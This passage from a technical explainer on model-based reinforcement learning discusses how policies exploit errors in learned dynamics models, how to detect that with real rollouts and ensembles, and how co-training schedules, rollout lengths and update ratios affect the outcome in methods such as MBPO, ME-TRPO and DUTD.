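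The formula fits the 2015 finding by Jiang and colleagues that scarce data favour a shorter planning horizon, and it gives a rough estimate of how much more data a longer horizon needs. If the model is a table of observed frequencies, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The safe horizon then grows only with the fourth root, so doubling it takes about 16 times as much data. A shorter horizon also reduces the value of distant rewards. At an effective horizon of 11, a cup grasped at step 40 is worth 0.02, compared with 0.13 at the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier. The guarantee applies to these heavily discounted returns, so it doesn't prevent an agent from giving up on the cup because it is too far away.

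### Why δ is so hard to measure

All of this depends on δ, which can hardly ever be known in practice because it is a maximum over every state and action, including those the arm has never tried. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that a model accurate everywhere needs data from all parts of the state space, which is often impossible to collect. They add that such accuracy may also be pointless, since a model for teaching a robot to walk need not be accurate about every way the robot can crash.

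Checking even a single state takes many trials because each visit shows only one outcome, not a probability. To estimate a 50% chance with a standard error of one percentage point, the engineers would have to repeat the same action from the same state 2,500 times.

A further problem for robots is that total variation distance ignores how far off a prediction is. If the real and predicted next states are each a single point, the total variation distance is 1 whether they are a millimetre or a metre apart, and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. Adding noise helps only a little. If the real position varies with a standard deviation of 5 mm, a prediction with the right spread but centred 1 mm off still gives a total variation distance of 0.08.

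*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of the lemma that instead uses the model's average error on the logged data, plus a term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Engineers can estimate the average error, but the resulting limit on the error in predicted return is extremely loose. Suppose the effective horizon is 20, the model has no error on the logged data, and the new policy turns left 50.7% of the time where the old one did so 50% of the time. The limit already allows the predicted return to be off by 10.6 out of a possible 20. Wei and colleagues also note that the purpose of training is to move away from the old policy, and that a network of limited size may keep some error however much data it gets.

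The theory shows how errors scale with the horizon, but engineers need measurements to tell whether a particular policy is exploiting a particular model.

### Low prediction error, poor policy

Prediction error, the obvious thing to measure, is a surprisingly weak guide to whether a model is accurate enough to train a policy. The model is trained to predict accurately and the policy to get a high return, and neither objective takes account of the other. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. A model of the robot arm can lower its average error by predicting the elbow's position more precisely while still predicting poorly whether the gripper has the cup.

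Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared each model's log-likelihood with the reward earned by a planner using that model. Log-likelihood is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened. On data from expert behaviour, higher log-likelihood tended to go with higher reward, with a lot of scatter. On data spread over the whole state space, they found no clear trend.

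In one experiment, researchers searched for an accurate model that leads to bad plans. They took a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search procedure lowered the reward while penalising any loss of log-likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the log-likelihood improved slightly. The predictions changed only a little, but enough to alter the planned actions at one critical moment. This shows that such models exist close to good ones. Ordinary training does not search for them, though, so the result is little evidence of how often they arise by accident.

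They also tested the planner after every pass through the training data, for 50 cart-pole models of each type. With models that predict a probability distribution, the reward rose, peaked and then declined, while the held-out error was still slowly improving at the 500th pass. Early stopping, the remedy for overfitting described earlier, would not have ended training before the reward declined.

These results come from small networks on simulated toy tasks, and later evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on solutions to the problem and call the relation between model learning and policy optimisation highly nuanced. They cite work in which further gains in model accuracy improved the policy less and less. They compare the problem to self-driving car software, where the part that forecasts traffic can pass its own test and still fail once it is connected to the part that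 steers.

### Comparing predicted and real returns

A direct check for exploitation is to run the policy in reality from time to time. Suppose the engineers train the arm's policy in a fixed model and pause after four of the training rounds to test it on the physical arm. The numbers are invented:

| Round | Predicted success | Real success | Model error on old reaches set aside | Model error on the current policy's reaches | Spread among five models |
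| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 5 mm | 5 mm | 2 mm |
| 5 | 62% | 58% | 5 mm | 8 mm | 3 mm |
| 10 | 80% | 61% | 5 mm | 11 mm | 3 mm |
| 15 | 93% | 44% | 5 mm | 13 mm | 3 mm |

The gap between predicted and real success grows from 2 points to 49, and after round 10 the real success rate falls while the predicted one keeps rising. That combination is the clearest sign of exploitation. A gap alone is weaker evidence, because the model may overrate every policy by the same amount. For a fair comparison, the engineers should use the same starting positions, episode length and discount factor in the learned model and the real environment.

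Detecting exploitation by comparing scores in the model and in reality also requires enough episodes. In the fireball game at a temperature of 1.00, the controller survived on average 277 fewer steps in reality than in the model. But individual episodes varied so much that with ten episodes on each side, the standard error of that difference would be about 270 steps, and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 episodes on each side, the standard error would be about 86 steps, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

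In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that one would expect to exploit its model. The planner takes a few action sequences proposed by a policy and improves each one by following the slope of the predicted return through the learned model. They tested a version built on a Dreamer agent on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. The actual returns came from a hand-written simulator, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They describe the differences between predicted and actual returns as "quite small" and conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They credit the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step.

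Another possible reason, given the optimiser's curse, is that their planner improves only 5 candidate sequences, once each, whereas the older planners in their comparison tried 1,000 sequences over 10 rounds. The result also comes from a single task. On a harder one, in which a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions has to run, they measured the value function of TD-MPC2, a related planning method. The value function overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them by the end.

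The dog task also shows the main weakness of this check. When TD-MPC2 trained without its planner, its value estimates for its own policy were nearly right, yet the policy was poor. Spieler and Behnke then gave it episodes from a much stronger policy. Its value estimates for these were far too low and practically all the same, apparently because it had never encountered actions that good. Such an agent passes the check because its predictions are correct for its own actions, and the check doesn't cover the better actions it should have taken. The check would also miss the arm model's underrating of the slow grab from above.

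### Testing the model on the current policy's data

The engineers can use the same real episodes to test the model's individual predictions. Before adding the new transitions to the training data, they compare each predicted next state with the actual one. In the invented table, the error on old reaches stays at 5 mm because neither the model nor those reaches change. The error on the current policy's reaches rises to 13 mm, which shows the distribution shift.

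A model's error on the states that a working controller visits can give an early warning of falling reward. Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models on data from the whole state space and found that this error began to rise before the controller's reward began to fall. In models trained only on a controller's own data, error instead grew rapidly elsewhere in the state space. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats such specialisation as tolerable for a single task but a critical problem once the environment changes.

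This test shows where the model is wrong, which a comparison of returns does not, but it doesn't show whether the errors matter. An error of 13 mm in the elbow may be harmless, while one of 3 mm at the rim of the cup determines whether the grasp works. An average can also hide a rare failure, such as a missed end of episode. Since each prediction starts from a real state, the test doesn't measure how errors compound over a rollout. The engineers can measure this by feeding the model's output back in for as many steps as the policy trains on and comparing the result with the real trajectory.

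### Disagreement in an ensemble

Real episodes are expensive, so engineers can use an ensemble to try to detect bad predictions without running more of them. They fit several models to the same log, each from a different random starting point, and compare the predictions. These should be similar where the log has many examples and vary more where it has few, because each model extrapolates differently, so a wide spread is a warning that the predictions may be wrong.

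Spieler and Behnke measured how well such a warning works on the dog task, with an ensemble of five value functions (not environment models). They report rank correlations, which are 1 when two quantities put the episodes in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite:

| How the agent chose actions | Disagreement and actual return | Disagreement and size of the value error |
| --- | --- | --- |
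| Policy alone | −0.93 | 0.68 |
| Planner based on random sampling | −0.88 | 0.68 |
| Dream-MPC | −0.80 | 0.46 |

Episodes with high disagreement among the models nearly always went badly. Disagreement was a weaker guide to how wrong the estimates were, and weakest for Dream-MPC. Spieler and Behnke suspect that frequent replanning compensates for some errors, and that Dream-MPC stays closer to the actions its policy would choose. Another possible reason is that Dream-MPC subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return it maximises, so it tends to end up with errors on which the models agree.

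An ensemble cannot detect those shared errors. Suppose five models predict that the sideways grab succeeds 69%, 70%, 70%, 71% and 72% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. They agree because they learned from the same few lucky grabs, or because none is large enough to represent a tipping cup. In the invented training run, the spread stays at 3 mm while the real error climbs to 13 mm. Low disagreement therefore means only that the log and the type of network led all the models to the same answer.

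### Ranking saved policies

The last check applies the definition of exploitability to policies the engineers already have. They save the policy at intervals, estimate each saved version's return in the model and in reality, and count how many pairs of versions rank in the same order in both. A model that overrates every policy equally should pass this check, and it does, because the order is unchanged.

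In the invented run, the model ranks the policies from rounds 15, 10, 5 and 1 in that order, best first, while their true order is 10, 5, 15, 1. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs, but three of those four include the clumsy policy from round 1, which any reasonable model would rank last. Among the other three policies, the rankings agree on only one pair of three. An engineer choosing between good policies should therefore test the model's ranking on good policies only.

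That takes many more real episodes, because good policies have similar success rates. If one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 75%, engineers need roughly 640 real attempts with each for the difference to be twice its standard error. Physical robots rarely get that many, which is one reason to be careful with the rank agreement figures for robot simulators in a later section. Even a perfect ranking covers only the saved versions of the policy. If training continues in the same model, the policy at round 20 can still exploit an error that no earlier version reached.

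## What changes when agent and model are updated in turns or at the same time?

In the invented training run, the engineers tested the arm's policy in reality four times and used the results only to judge the model. They could also have trained the model on those results. Suppose that by round 10 the policy relied on the sideways grab, whose success rate the model overestimated. The real episodes from that round would then include many failed sideways grabs. A model refitted with those failures would predict a lower success rate for the grab, and further training would move the policy away from it.

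All forms of co-training rely on this correction. Training moves the policy towards actions whose return the model overestimates, real episodes record what these actions lead to, and refitting lowers the estimate. The pull towards model errors is harmful when the model is fixed, but useful here because it sends the arm to collect data where a wrong prediction matters most. Ibarz and colleagues call this an effective tool on physical robots when broad data can't be collected in advance. According to Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, control engineers had long done the same by hand, fitting a model, testing the resulting controller, and going back for more data if it performed badly.

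The correction comes from the new real episodes, and alternation without them achieves very little. Suppose the engineers have only the 80 recorded reaches and refit the model after every change in the policy. Each refit minimises the prediction error on the same 80 reaches, and the policy appears nowhere in that calculation. They get the same model back, apart from the randomness of training, and it still overrates the sideways grab. (A refit can help without new data if the engineers also change what the model is trained to do. A later section covers a method that trains the model against the policy.)

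In large environments, the model also needs fresh data because an agent can reach some places only after it has learned to get around. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber therefore recommend repeating the loop of collecting data, fitting the model and training the agent for harder tasks. They needed only one pass for their own simple games, because random play gave them enough data.

### A game between policy and model

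Rajeswaran and colleagues describe co-training as a game with two players. Write V(π, M) for the return that the model M predicts for the policy π, and ℓ(M, π) for the model's average prediction error on the states and actions that π visits in the real environment. Then

the policy player chooses π to maximise V(π, M)

the model player chooses M to minimise ℓ(M, π)

The policy and model players' optimisation problems are linked because each player's score depends on the other's choice. The game isn't adversarial, though, since the model player's score doesn't improve when the policy does badly.

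At an equilibrium, neither the policy nor the model can improve its score by changing alone. The policy is the best one according to the model, and the model is as accurate as it can be on that policy's real data. If the model's error on that data is close to zero, the predicted return is close to the real return. A policy that depends on false rewards can't be part of an equilibrium with so small an error, because the model would have a large error on that policy's data.

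To find an equilibrium, Rajeswaran and colleagues borrow from Stackelberg games, in which one player leads and the other follows. The leader chooses while taking into account how the follower will respond. An exact calculation would therefore include how a small change by the leader alters the follower's best response. The practical algorithms leave this part of the gradient out. What remains of the theory is the order of the updates and their pace: the follower trains until it is close to its best response, and the leader takes a small step. (So the "leader" is the slow one, which takes some getting used to.)

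### Four schedules

With k counting the rounds, simultaneous small steps look like this:

πₖ₊₁ = πₖ + α ∇V(πₖ, Mₖ)

Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ − β ∇ℓ(Mₖ, πₖ)

The gradients are taken with respect to the policy's and the model's parameters, and α and β are the step sizes. Both the policy and the model are updated using the other's old version.

Simultaneous best responses replace the small steps with full optimisation:

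πₖ₊₁ = the policy that maximises V(π, Mₖ)

Mₖ₊₁ = the model that minimises ℓ(M, πₖ)

With the policy as leader, the engineers first refit the model fully to the current policy's data, then move the policy a little in the new model:

Mₖ₊₁ = the model that minimises ℓ(M, πₖ)

πₖ₊₁ = πₖ + α ∇V(πₖ, Mₖ₊₁)

With the model as leader, they first optimise the policy fully in the current model, collect real data with it, and then move the model a little:

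πₖ₊₁ = the policy that maximises V(π, Mₖ)

Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ − β ∇ℓ(Mₖ, πₖ₊₁)

In practice, Rajeswaran and colleagues retrain the model in this last schedule on all the real data collected since the start, instead of taking a single small step. This slows the model down in a similar way, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. If the batches are equally large, the tenth makes up a tenth of the data. With the policy as leader, they keep only about the latest 2,500 real steps, which on the longer tasks often covers two to five rounds. The two leader schedules therefore also differ in how much old data the model trains on, and this difference matters a good deal.

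### An example with three actions

Suppose the arm has only three actions, and the first model gets two of them wrong:

| Action | Real reward | Predicted reward at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The policy has used only action A so far. This simplified example assumes that a few real attempts reveal an action's reward exactly, and that the model is a table that keeps its starting prediction for any action without data.

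Training with a fixed model settles on B, where the predicted return stays at 2.4 and the real return at 0 no matter how long training continues.

With the model as leader, the policy switches to B in round 1. All real attempts at B fail, so the refitted model estimates B at 0. In round 2 the policy returns to A and stays there.

With the policy as leader, the same correction happens with fewer attempts at B. If a small step moves 10% of the probability to B, the policy uses B for a tenth of its attempts in round 1. Those attempts correct the model, and the policy returns to A in round 2. With noisier rewards, the policy would need more attempts at B to find the mistake, but it still wouldn't have to switch to B entirely.

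Simultaneous best responses waste one more round than alternating ones. In round 1, the policy switches to B while the model is refitted to the old data from A. The new model therefore still rates B at 2.4, and the policy chooses B again in round 2. The model is refitted to the failures from round 1 only in round 2, so the policy returns to A in round 3.

When the agent and model update at the same time in small steps, the policy is slow to move to B and slow to return to A. Suppose the policy again shifts by 10 percentage points per round, and the model's error on B shrinks each round by half the share of attempts that used B. At first, B is rare and the model barely changes. By the time its prediction for B drops below 1.0, in round 7, the policy uses B 70% of the time, and it takes seven more rounds to get back to A.

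| Schedule | Back on A for good | Total reward lost compared with A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed model | never | 1.0 in every round |
| Simultaneous small steps | round 14 | 4.9 |
| Simultaneous best responses | round 3 | 2.0 |
| Model as leader | round 2 | 1.0 |
| Policy as leader | round 2 | 0.1 |

The exact losses depend on the invented step sizes. With larger steps, the small-step schedule would lose less.

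All of this assumes that the model retains what it learned about B. If the engineers instead refit it from scratch on only the newest round, it predicts 0 for B after round 1, so the policy uses A in round 2. The data from round 2 contain only A, so the prediction for B returns to 2.4 and the policy uses B again in round 3. The policy alternates between the two forever and earns 0.5 on average. If the engineers keep the latest five rounds, the policy still returns to B, but only every sixth round.

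The game as defined allows this, because the model player is scored only on the current policy's data. While the policy uses A, a table with B at 0 has the same error as one with B at 2.4. Whether the policy stays on A depends on which table the refit produces.

And no schedule ever tries C, the best action of the three.

### Results on simulated robots

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the four schedules on simulated robots. A three-fingered claw had to turn a faucet to a given angle, a four-legged robot had to turn to face a given direction, a seven-jointed arm had to reach given points in space, and a robotic hand had to turn a pen in its fingers to point in a given direction. The goals changed at random between episodes. They ran each schedule with five random seeds.

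The agent learned all four tasks under both leader schedules, with almost steady improvement, and it learned faster with the policy as leader. Simultaneous small steps eventually reached a success rate of nearly 100%, but they needed far more real data, and the success rate fluctuated a lot. On the claw and the four-legged robot, they needed about as much data as SAC, a leading method that uses no model. Simultaneous best responses never made consistent progress. That is much worse than the single lost round in the example, probably because the model here is a neural network rather than a table. Refitting it to one policy's data can change its predictions for all the others, and the next policy may then be entirely different.

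The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of taking turns, because the schedules it compares differ in more than the order of updates. Simultaneous small steps also differ from the policy-as-leader schedule in how thoroughly the engineers refit the model, and best responses differ from the model-as-leader schedule in how fast the model changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues themselves attribute the slow learning to cautious updates to both agent and model, and the instability to large changes to both, so their explanations concern step size. The results therefore support updating one of the two quickly and the other slowly more clearly than they support taking turns. The paper also describes tuning the two leader schedules, mainly on the claw task, and mentions no comparable effort for the other two.

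Results on three standard benchmarks were compared with published curves. For the pendulum and a one-legged hopper, the policy-as-leader schedule needed about half as much real data as MBPO, the method Janner and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also measured how errors in the predicted angle of the faucet grow over a rollout on the claw task, at three stages of training. The errors fell as training went on, and over long rollouts they were only about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. They didn't always grow with rollout length, and in some cases they shrank towards the end. A good policy turns the faucet to the goal in both the model and the real environment (here a hand-written simulator), so the final angles are nearly the same even if the faucet moved differently along the way. The errors were also smaller when the policy could react to each predicted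 state than when the model had to replay a fixed list of actions. Rajeswaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy stays in states where the model is accurate. Feedback probably helps too, because a policy that keeps steering towards the goal cancels some of the model's errors.

Another experiment changed the arm task halfway through training to test which leader copes better with a changing world. When the length of the forearm changed, which made the old data wrong, the schedule with the policy as leader recovered faster. Its small store of data soon contained only data from the new arm. When the goals moved to a different region, the old data were still correct, and the schedule with the model as leader recovered faster. It had a more broadly accurate model and fully re-optimised the policy in every round. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from one task and one change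 of each kind.

Later support for the leader idea is mostly indirect. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) applied it to a policy and a learned reward function instead of a learned environment. They too found that each choice of leader has different benefits when the environment changes. They also cite proofs that leader-follower schedules converge and cycle less, but the proofs assume smooth cost functions.

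### What the old data are good for

In the example, the policy cycles unless the model keeps its data on B. Eight years before the game formulation, Ross and Bagnell proved a guarantee for a method that likewise keeps its old data. The method starts from some model, finds a policy that is close to optimal in it, collects real data, refits the model to all the data collected so far, and repeats. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as a human expert. Rajeswaran and colleagues count this method among those with the model as leader.

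The guarantee depends on a property called no regret. Regret is the average difference per round between the models' prediction error on that round's new data and the error of the single model that would have done best over all rounds in hindsight. A no-regret method brings this average down to zero as the rounds go on.

The example with three actions shows why keeping old data matters. If the error is the squared difference between the predicted and real reward, the perfect table has an error of 0 in every round. A model that keeps all its data makes one mistake, in round 1, with an error of 2.4² = 5.76. Averaged over 10 rounds, that is a regret of 0.58, and over 100 rounds it is 0.06. A model that keeps only the newest data makes the same mistake every other round, so its regret stays near 2.9 however long it trains.

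When a false reward attracts the policy, running the policy collects real data that contradict that reward, and all later models have to fit those data too. If some model in the class fits all the collected data well, the policy can't keep running into large new errors, because the average error of the successive models has to approach that of the best model. Ross and Bagnell conclude that either the method finds good policies or no available model fits all the data, in which case the engineers need a better class of models. Fitting the model only once gives no such guarantee, because a model can fit its data well and still lead to a bad policy.

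The guarantee covers the best policy of the whole run, or one chosen at random from the run, but not necessarily the last one, although in the paper's experiments the last was often just as good. No-regret methods also exist mainly for models whose fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local optimum, such as linear models. The guarantee therefore doesn't generally extend to neural networks, though the result is still a good reason to keep old data when training them.

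### When the old data get in the way

If the model can't fit all its data, fitting data from old policies can make it less accurate on the current one. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in MBPO on four simulated robots. MBPO trains its model on random samples from all data so far, so every past policy counts equally. The model's error on fresh data from the current policy was higher than its average error over all past policies, even though the current policy is the only one that trains in the model. Training the model for longer hardly helped.

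The method still uses data from old policies, because each policy runs for too few real steps to fit a model on its data alone. It weights each old policy by the inverse of its distance from the current one, measured as the total variation distance between the two policies' choices of action. For three old policies at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. The current policy gets a separate share. With this weighting, existing methods needed less real data and ended with higher returns.

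This fits the faster learning with the policy as leader, but one of the claw measurements conflicts with it. The model trained mostly on recent data was more accurate only at the start, and by the end of training, the model trained on all the data had the lower error on its own policy. The networks and tasks differ, and Wang and colleagues suspect that limited capacity is part of the problem, so a larger network might be accurate on both old and recent data.

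Old data do more harm when the real environment changes. Suppose the policy has used A for 100 rounds, and then a worn gripper lowers A's real reward from 1.0 to 0.3. A model that averages all its data needs another 250 rounds before its prediction for A falls to 0.5, the level of C. A model that keeps only the latest five rounds reaches that level in four rounds, but it no longer has any data on B.

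One way to avoid both problems is to delete old data only where new data have replaced them. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removes old samples that lie close to newly observed ones. In the example, the first failures with the worn gripper would replace the old results for A and leave the result for B alone. The paper applies the method to a deep-learning version of Dyna and to two more recent agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. It reports that they can then adapt to local changes in the reward while staying accurate elsewhere, which they could not do under the usual practice of discarding the oldest data first.

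### Why C is never tried

Even with a perfect memory and an unchanging world, the policy in the example stays on A and never finds out about C. Co-training corrects overestimates because the policy tests them. But the policy avoids whatever the model underestimates, so no new data arrive to correct the estimate, as with the shortcut in Sutton's maze.

The theorem of Rajeswaran and colleagues about equilibria contains the same asymmetry. Their proof splits the real loss, which is the real return of the best policy minus that of the trained one, into parts. For the three actions, with C as the best choice, the parts are:

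| | Fixed model, policy on B | After co-training, policy on A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much the model underrates C | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Predicted reward of C minus that of the chosen action | 0.5 − 2.4 = −1.9 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 |
| How much the model overrates the chosen action | 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Real loss | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Co-training removes the overestimate of the chosen action and leaves the underestimate of C exactly as it was. For rewards between 0 and 1, the general statement is

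real loss ≤ 2γ√ε / (1 − γ)² + η + 2D / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the model's error on the trained policy's own real data, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and η is how far that policy falls short of the best one in the model. With a large enough network, more data and computation can make both small. D is the mismatch between the states and actions that the best policy would really visit and those that the model predicts for it. Nobody has run that policy, and nothing in the game reduces D. Because of D, a game can have several equilibria of very different quality. In the example, the policy could settle on A or C, but not B.

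The guarantee of Ross and Bagnell leaves the same gap. For a model fitted once, their limit on the loss contains two ratios. The first is how much more often some situation occurs under the learned policy than in the exploration data, and the second is the same ratio for the good policy used as a comparison. The learned policy's ratio tends to be large, because optimisation favours poorly explored regions where the model predicts good results. Collecting data with the learned policies removes this ratio from the limit, but the good policy's ratio remains. If exploration uses C in 10% of attempts and the good policy always uses it, the remaining ratio is 10. If exploration never uses C, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit on the loss.

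Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing at the centre. They repeated each experiment 20 times with three sources of exploration data, and their method beat a model fitted only to exploration data with all three. They also ran an older method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert's flights only in the first round and then relies on its own policies. It improved at first and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further expert data. The first expert flights stay in the collection, but their share shrinks as the policy's own data accumulate, and a model that can't fit everything will fit them poorly. Ross and Bagnell's method avoids this by keeping exploration data at a fixed half of the collection.

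Without an expert, the policy has to explore for itself. If it chooses at random among the three actions in 10% of its attempts, one attempt in 30 uses C. It has about an even chance of trying C within 20 attempts, and a 97% chance within 100. Random exploration needs few attempts here, but it works poorly for a robot, because a better grasp takes many coordinated steps that random motor movements will almost never produce.

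A more directed method is to reward the policy for going where the models in an ensemble disagree. If their predictions for C average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a bonus of twice the standard deviation raises C to 1.1, just above A, and the policy tries it. The same bonus would be a bad idea in fixed-model training because it would attract the policy to predictions that nobody will check. The bonus also won't lead the policy to C if every model predicts 0.5 for it.

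## How long should each be trained before the other is updated?

In the example with three actions, the model was a table, and a few real attempts corrected it immediately. Neural networks need many training steps to learn from new data, so engineers must decide how long to train the model and the policy on each turn.

The policy can be trained for too few or too many rounds before the model is updated. In the invented training run with a fixed model, the policy's real success rate was highest at round 10 and had fallen by round 15. If engineers return to the physical arm after round 1, the policy misses most of what it could have learned from the model, and if they wait until round 15, it loses a good part of that gain by exploiting the model's errors. The model also has a best stopping point. After too few training steps, it predicts much the same outcome for every reach. After too many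 steps on the first 80 reaches, it has memorised the bumped table, and the policy then trains on predictions that include the bump.

*On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-offs and adds that the best settings may change during a run. A number of training steps that makes the model overfit a log of 80 reaches could well be too small for a log of 8,000.

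### Stopping when the models no longer agree

The simplest rule is to train the policy until its predicted return stops rising. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) found that this rule made training highly unstable on the harder simulated robots. With a single model of a simulated swimmer, the predicted return had risen by the end of each round of policy training, while the real return had fallen. Scoring the policy from starting states kept out of its training wasn't enough to fix this, because the scores came from the same model and contained the same errors.

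Their method, ME-TRPO, uses an ensemble instead. One round goes like this:

1. The policy collects 3,000 steps of real experience (6,000 for the humanoid robot).
2. Each model trains on the data collected so far, until its held-out error has not fallen for 25 passes.
3. The policy trains on rollouts in which a randomly chosen model predicts each step.
4. After every 5 policy updates, the program estimates the policy's return in each model separately. Training continues as long as the return has improved in more than 70% of the models. If the share stays too low for 25 updates, the round ends.

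With five models, "more than 70%" means at least four. If a change to the policy is worthless and each model has an even chance of showing an improvement, at least four models out of five will show one 19% of the time. The figure falls to 5% for at least 8 models out of 10, and to 2% for at least 15 out of 20. These figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic for models that share all their data.

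Performance kept improving as Kurutach and colleagues increased the ensemble from 1 model to 5, 10 and 20. The improvement was largest for the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called the ant, which have more complicated dynamics. Over six tasks, ME-TRPO matched methods without a model while using about a hundredth as much real data. The episodes lasted only 100 or 200 steps, though, and the method was given the reward function. Training was also slow, taking about 110 hours on one graphics processor for the ant, mostly to fit the ensemble.

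In a comparison of stopping rules, ending each round according to the policy's real return was, surprisingly, not the best rule. The real return was available because the "real" robot was itself a hand-written simulation. This rule was too cautious, so the policy explored little and the models learned from poor data. As noted earlier, a policy's mistakes produce useful data when somebody refits the model afterwards. A fixed number of updates per round also worked well, provided that somebody had found the right number.

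### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO, Janner and colleagues' method, updates the policy 20 to 40 times for each real step but limits how long it runs in the model. Each rollout starts from a real state picked at random from the robot's log and lasts only k steps. With the robot arm, the policy could start from a recorded position halfway through a reach and try a different motor turn, and the rollout would end a moment later. The program generates 400 of these rollouts per real step. The policy can still learn about distant rewards because a value function estimates the return after the rollout ends.

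The reasoning behind the short rollouts starts from a bound on how far the real return can fall below the predicted one. Let ε_π be the distance between the current policy and the older one that collected the data, let ε_m be the model's error under the current policy, and let h be the effective horizon. A little algebra reduces the bound, apart from a constant factor, to

γᵏ ε_π h + k ε_m

The part with ε_π is there because the older policy chose the starting states. It shrinks with longer rollouts, which take the current policy further from those states. The part with ε_m grows, because each predicted step adds model error. Lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the total only if

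γᵏ ε_π > ε_m

For k = 0, this means the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π. If γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best rollout length is 11 steps with a model error of 0.09 and zero with an error of 0.11.

At first, Janner and colleagues could only bound the model's error under the current policy by its error on the old data plus twice the change in the policy, ε_π. This sum is always more than ε_π, so under this bound it was best never to use the model. Their measurements, described earlier, showed that the actual error grows more slowly when the model has more data, which justified short rollouts. They did not use the formula to calculate the rollout length k.

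For the one-legged hopper, the rollout length k stayed at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then rose steadily to 15 by step 100,000. Keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned less from them than from short ones, and it could not learn effectively from 500-step rollouts. On another set of simulated robots, Lai and colleagues found that even two-step rollouts led to worse performance than one-step rollouts.

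On the ant task, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the return that SAC, which uses no model, reached after 3 million. On the hopper task, giving SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO made it learn only marginally faster, so the extra updates alone don't explain MBPO's gain. Short rollouts are still a standard recommendation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the policy's training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many predicted transitions as real ones, and calls the real ones essential anchors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

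Janner and colleagues also checked for exploitation. A trained hopper policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. From this one policy on one task, they conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. Across the other tasks, predicted returns tended to be lower than real ones, which later turned out to matter, although it looks harmless.

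### Letting held-out error set the pace

MBPO normally retrains its model every 250 real steps, whether or not the model needs it. *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard, 2023) introduces DUTD, which adjusts the update-to-data ratio during the run. This ratio is the number of training steps the model gets for each new step of real experience. DUTD applies early stopping to a growing dataset of real experience.

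DUTD sets some complete episodes aside and never trains on them. Every 500 real steps, it measures the model's error on these episodes and compares it with the previous measurement:

new ratio = old ratio × 1.3, if the held-out error has fallen

new ratio = old ratio / 1.3, if it has not

A falling error means the model can still benefit from more training, while a rising one is a sign of overfitting. Suppose the model starts with one update per 16 real steps. After the error falls three times in a row, the model gets one update per 7.3 steps. If the error then rises, it gets one per 9.5. The ratio never stops changing, because even a tiny change in the error moves it up or down by the full factor.

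Dorka and colleagues tested DUTD mainly on DreamerV2, an agent that learns from camera images, and measured held-out error as the error in the predicted images. Every 100,000 real steps, they collected another 3,000 steps for the held-out set. This lets DUTD detect overfitting, but the held-out episodes may come from much older policies, so DUTD can miss errors that only the current policy encounters.

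The Atari 100k benchmark has 26 video games, with about two hours of play per game. Dorka and colleagues report that on this benchmark, DUTD raised the average score of the middle half of the runs by roughly 300% over DreamerV2's default of one update per 16 steps. Most of this gain seems to come from a poor default, since fixed intervals of 2 and 4 steps did about as well as DUTD, whose own interval averaged 3.9 steps. Updating at every step did worse than updating every 2 steps, so more updates were not always better. DUTD's practical advantage is that it finds a good interval within a single run, while the search over fixed intervals took 780 runs (6 intervals × 26 games × 5 random seeds).

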